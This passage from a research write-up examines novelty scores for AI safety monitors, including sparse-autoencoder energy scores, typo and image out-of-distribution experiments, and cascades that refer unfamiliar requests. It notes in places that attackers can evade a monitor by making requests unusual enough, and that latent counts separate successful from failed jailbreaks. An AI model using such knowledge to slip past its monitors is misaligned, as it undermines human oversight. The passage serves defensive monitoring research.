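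An activation with a median error and two common latents, each active at strength 1, scores 1 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 5.4. If the error doubles and a rare latent also fires at strength 1, the score rises to 2 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 6.9 = 13.3.

The score doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the latents. Retraining a dictionary produces different latents, but this doesn't seem to be a problem for the score, since Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical results from dictionaries trained from three other random starting points. They excluded TopK autoencoders because these use a fixed number of latents, so an unfamiliar input can't activate more. This excludes many recent public dictionaries, although their reconstruction errors could still be informative.

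Both parts of the score compare an input with the dictionary's training text, which may be the wrong comparison for a monitor. A French sentence can be ordinary for a dictionary trained on multilingual web text but new to a probe trained on English examples. An operator could compute s and p_i from the probe's training inputs instead. Many latents would then have a p_i of zero, which makes the logarithm infinite, so the operator would have to set a small minimum for p_i.

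### Typos in simple stories

Nobody knows exactly what is unfamiliar to a commercial language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained their own, a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it on 650 million tokens of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The researchers then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals, with at most one typo per word. The model processes text one character at a time, so these typos don't change the number of tokens.

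The stories activated nearly 30% more distinct latents at layer 6 when every word had a typo. The average energy score rose from 528 for clean text to 569 when half the words had typos. It was 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare, so the score also responds to style. The formula makes the error term about 1 on typical training data, so the latents seem to account for nearly all of the score, although the researchers intended the two parts to be on a similar scale.

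They also tested how well different scores separated stories with typos from clean ones. One of these scores, entropy, measures the language model's own uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Novelty score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

For the heavier typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of the altered stories and flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. But the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the change, which an operator rarely knows in advance. When 20% of the words had typos, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so a monitor might catch more by using both.

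The next experiment tested three models on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Adding typos to 5% of the words in the questions lowered the accuracy of all three.

| Language model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

As the researchers added more typos, Llama's accuracy fell and the number of active latents at layer 19 rose. They could not check the latents of OpenAI's models because those models' activations are not public.

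Some of the fall in accuracy may come from memorised questions. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, a smaller drop than typos in 5% of the words caused on the original MMLU. The rise in active latents may also be partly an artefact. Llama's tokens are often pieces of words, so a misspelt word often needs more of them, which gives new latents more chances to fire. The character-level model doesn't have this problem, but it wasn't tested on MMLU.

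### Unfamiliar photographs

Most other tests of latents as novelty scores use images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains TopK autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier without changing the classifier. It then encodes all the classifier's training images and stores the average latent vector for each class at each layer. For each new image, the classifier predicts a class, and the score at each layer is the cosine similarity between the image's latents and that class's average.

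The method averages this similarity over the layers and flags the image as unfamiliar if the result is below a threshold. Suppose the average latents for "dog" are (3, 4, 0). An image with latents (6, 8, 0) has a similarity of 1, because only the pattern matters, not the strength. An image that the classifier also calls a dog, but with latents (0, 3, 4), has a similarity of 12/25, or 0.48.

The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To test changed classes, the researchers used eight other datasets whose images belonged to none of the 1,000. These included plants and animals, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. The researchers compared their method with seven others on two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50). In the table, "missed" is the share of unfamiliar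 images that a method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | AUROC, ViT | Missed, ViT | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Missed, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of latents | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDS) | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) | 0.890 | 35.8% | 0.856 | 40.3% |
| Features and outputs combined (VIM) | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
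| Stored class patterns (SHE) | 0.889 | 33.9% | 0.875 | 42.7% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |
| Largest output score (MLS) | 0.753 | 87.6% | 0.872 | 40.3% |
| Energy of the outputs (EBO) | 0.708 | 90.5% | 0.871 | 40.0% |

The latents did best on the transformer, but most of their lead comes from images that look nothing like the training photographs. On textures, digits, clothing and medical images, their AUROC was on average 0.05 higher than the Mahalanobis distance's. On the four harder datasets, the lead was less than 0.01. Subtle changes probably matter more for a monitor, since a disguised attack looks much more like an ordinary request than a handwritten digit looks like a photograph.

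The tests on changed inputs used three variants of ImageNet with the same classes but different-looking images. One had corrupted images, one had different cameras and lighting, and one had drawings or other renditions of the objects. Karmacharya and colleagues report that their method again had the best average on both classifiers, though by a smaller margin on ResNet-50. Using several layers gave a higher AUROC on every dataset than using only the last layer. Corrupted images were easiest to recognise at early layers, and renditions at the last layer.

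The extra layers may explain part of the advantage. The nearest-neighbour method gained even more from them, and it isn't clear whether it used the same layers in the main comparison. The latents also weren't very sparse, with up to 384 of 2,048 active at once in the transformer's later layers. One practical benefit is that the method stores only one average per class and layer, while a nearest-neighbour search needs a large set of reference images.

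The latents can also help explain why an image is unfamiliar. The researchers had GPT-5.5 describe each latent and then judge whether the most active ones fitted the image. The most active latents fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially at later layers. *Sparsity as a Key* also uses the pattern of active latents to detect unfamiliar images. For medical images, *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the representation along learned concepts and checks whether the prediction stays stable.

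This doesn't show that the similarity score would work for a language-model monitor. Images in a class such as "dog" look fairly similar, but a monitor's harmless class includes recipes, computer code and love letters, and an average over all of them may not resemble any of them. An operator would probably have to divide the harmless examples into many groups first.

### Acting on a novelty score

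A monitor with a novelty score can abstain, giving no verdict on inputs that score above a threshold. The system still has to do something with the request. If it refuses, it turns away people who write in less common languages or submit unusual documents. If it answers, attackers can avoid the monitor by making their requests strange enough.

Referring the input to a stronger classifier avoids this choice but adds delay and computation. A cascade like that of Kramár and colleagues could use a novelty score to send unfamiliar requests for a second check, even when the probe gives them a confidently low score.

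The benefit of referring unfamiliar requests to a stronger classifier depends on how well novelty predicts the probe's mistakes. Suppose 10% of requests are unfamiliar, and the probe misclassifies 20% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. If all the unfamiliar requests go to a stronger classifier that misclassifies 2% of every kind of request, the overall error rate falls to 2%. If the novelty score is unrelated to the probe's mistakes, so that a random 10% of requests are referred, the error rate falls only to 3.6%, although the stronger classifier handles just as many requests.

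Human reviewers can handle far fewer cases. If a service received a million requests a day and referred 1% of them to reviewers who spent two minutes on each, it would need about 42 people working eight hours a day. It would also have to let staff read private conversations.

Labelling unfamiliar inputs takes less work if a sample is enough, but the labels help only with later requests. Suresh and colleagues found some evidence that novelty is a good way to choose training examples. They sorted stories with typos into ten groups by energy score and retrained their small language model on them. Groups above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than the least unusual group. However, the most unusual group was no better than those just below it, and the gains on Llama were minimal. These experiments trained a language model to predict text, so they don't show how much a probe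 would gain from examples chosen the same way.

### An unusual input is not necessarily an error

A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along w. An unfamiliar change perpendicular to w raises the novelty score but does not change the probe's verdict, which may well be right. Probes often work on unfamiliar inputs. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, and these had an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a language model has mixed up information in its prompt. Without retraining, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, even with new vocabulary or new surrounding text. If a monitor referred all such inputs for checking, most of the checks would be wasted on verdicts that were already right.

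Trusting a probe because an input's novelty score is low is more dangerous than distrusting it because the score is high. The score depends only on the activation, while an error also depends on the correct label. If a company decides that a certain kind of chemistry question now counts as harmful, the activations and novelty scores stay the same, but the probe starts making errors.

The link between activations and labels can also differ between sources. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. The probes could partly separate correct from incorrect answers when trained and tested on data from the same source, but hardly at all when trained on a different task. New probes trained on each source could still do well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two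 had changed. A score that measures only how unusual the activations are may not reveal such a change.

Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, come closest to testing whether novelty predicts a probe's errors. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations of image networks, then compared the accuracy of the predictions for each test image with the image's distance from its nearest neighbour among 5,000 reference images. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

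If distance predicted errors perfectly, τ would be 1. When the network and classifier learned from the same dataset, τ ranged from −0.16 to 0.34, depending on the network and dataset. When they learned from different datasets, the highest τ was 0.11, which means that distance ordered only about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 18 values in this setting were negative, meaning that more unusual images tended to get more accurate predictions.

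Park and colleagues propose comparing several networks instead. If an image has the same neighbours in all of them, its representation is probably reliable. A score based on this agreement had a positive τ in every setting, but never above 0.16 when the datasets differed. It also requires either ten separately trained networks or ten slightly altered copies of one, which would take a lot of compute for a language model.

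No published study seems to have run an equivalent test on language-model probes. In the MMLU results, accuracy falls and the number of active latents rises as typos are added, but the results don't show that the questions with the most active latents are the ones the model gets wrong. The closest result is in the paper's safety application, where the number of extra latents distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones with 68% accuracy, although this predicts the language model's behaviour rather than a probe's mistakes.

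Researchers could test novelty scores directly with existing datasets. They could train a probe with one dataset left out, as Fomin did, and measure how well each novelty score separates the probe's errors from its correct predictions on that dataset. They should measure this separately for each dataset, because pooled results could make a score look useful when it only identifies the harder datasets. They should also include the distance between the probe's score and its threshold as a baseline, since a monitor already has that number.
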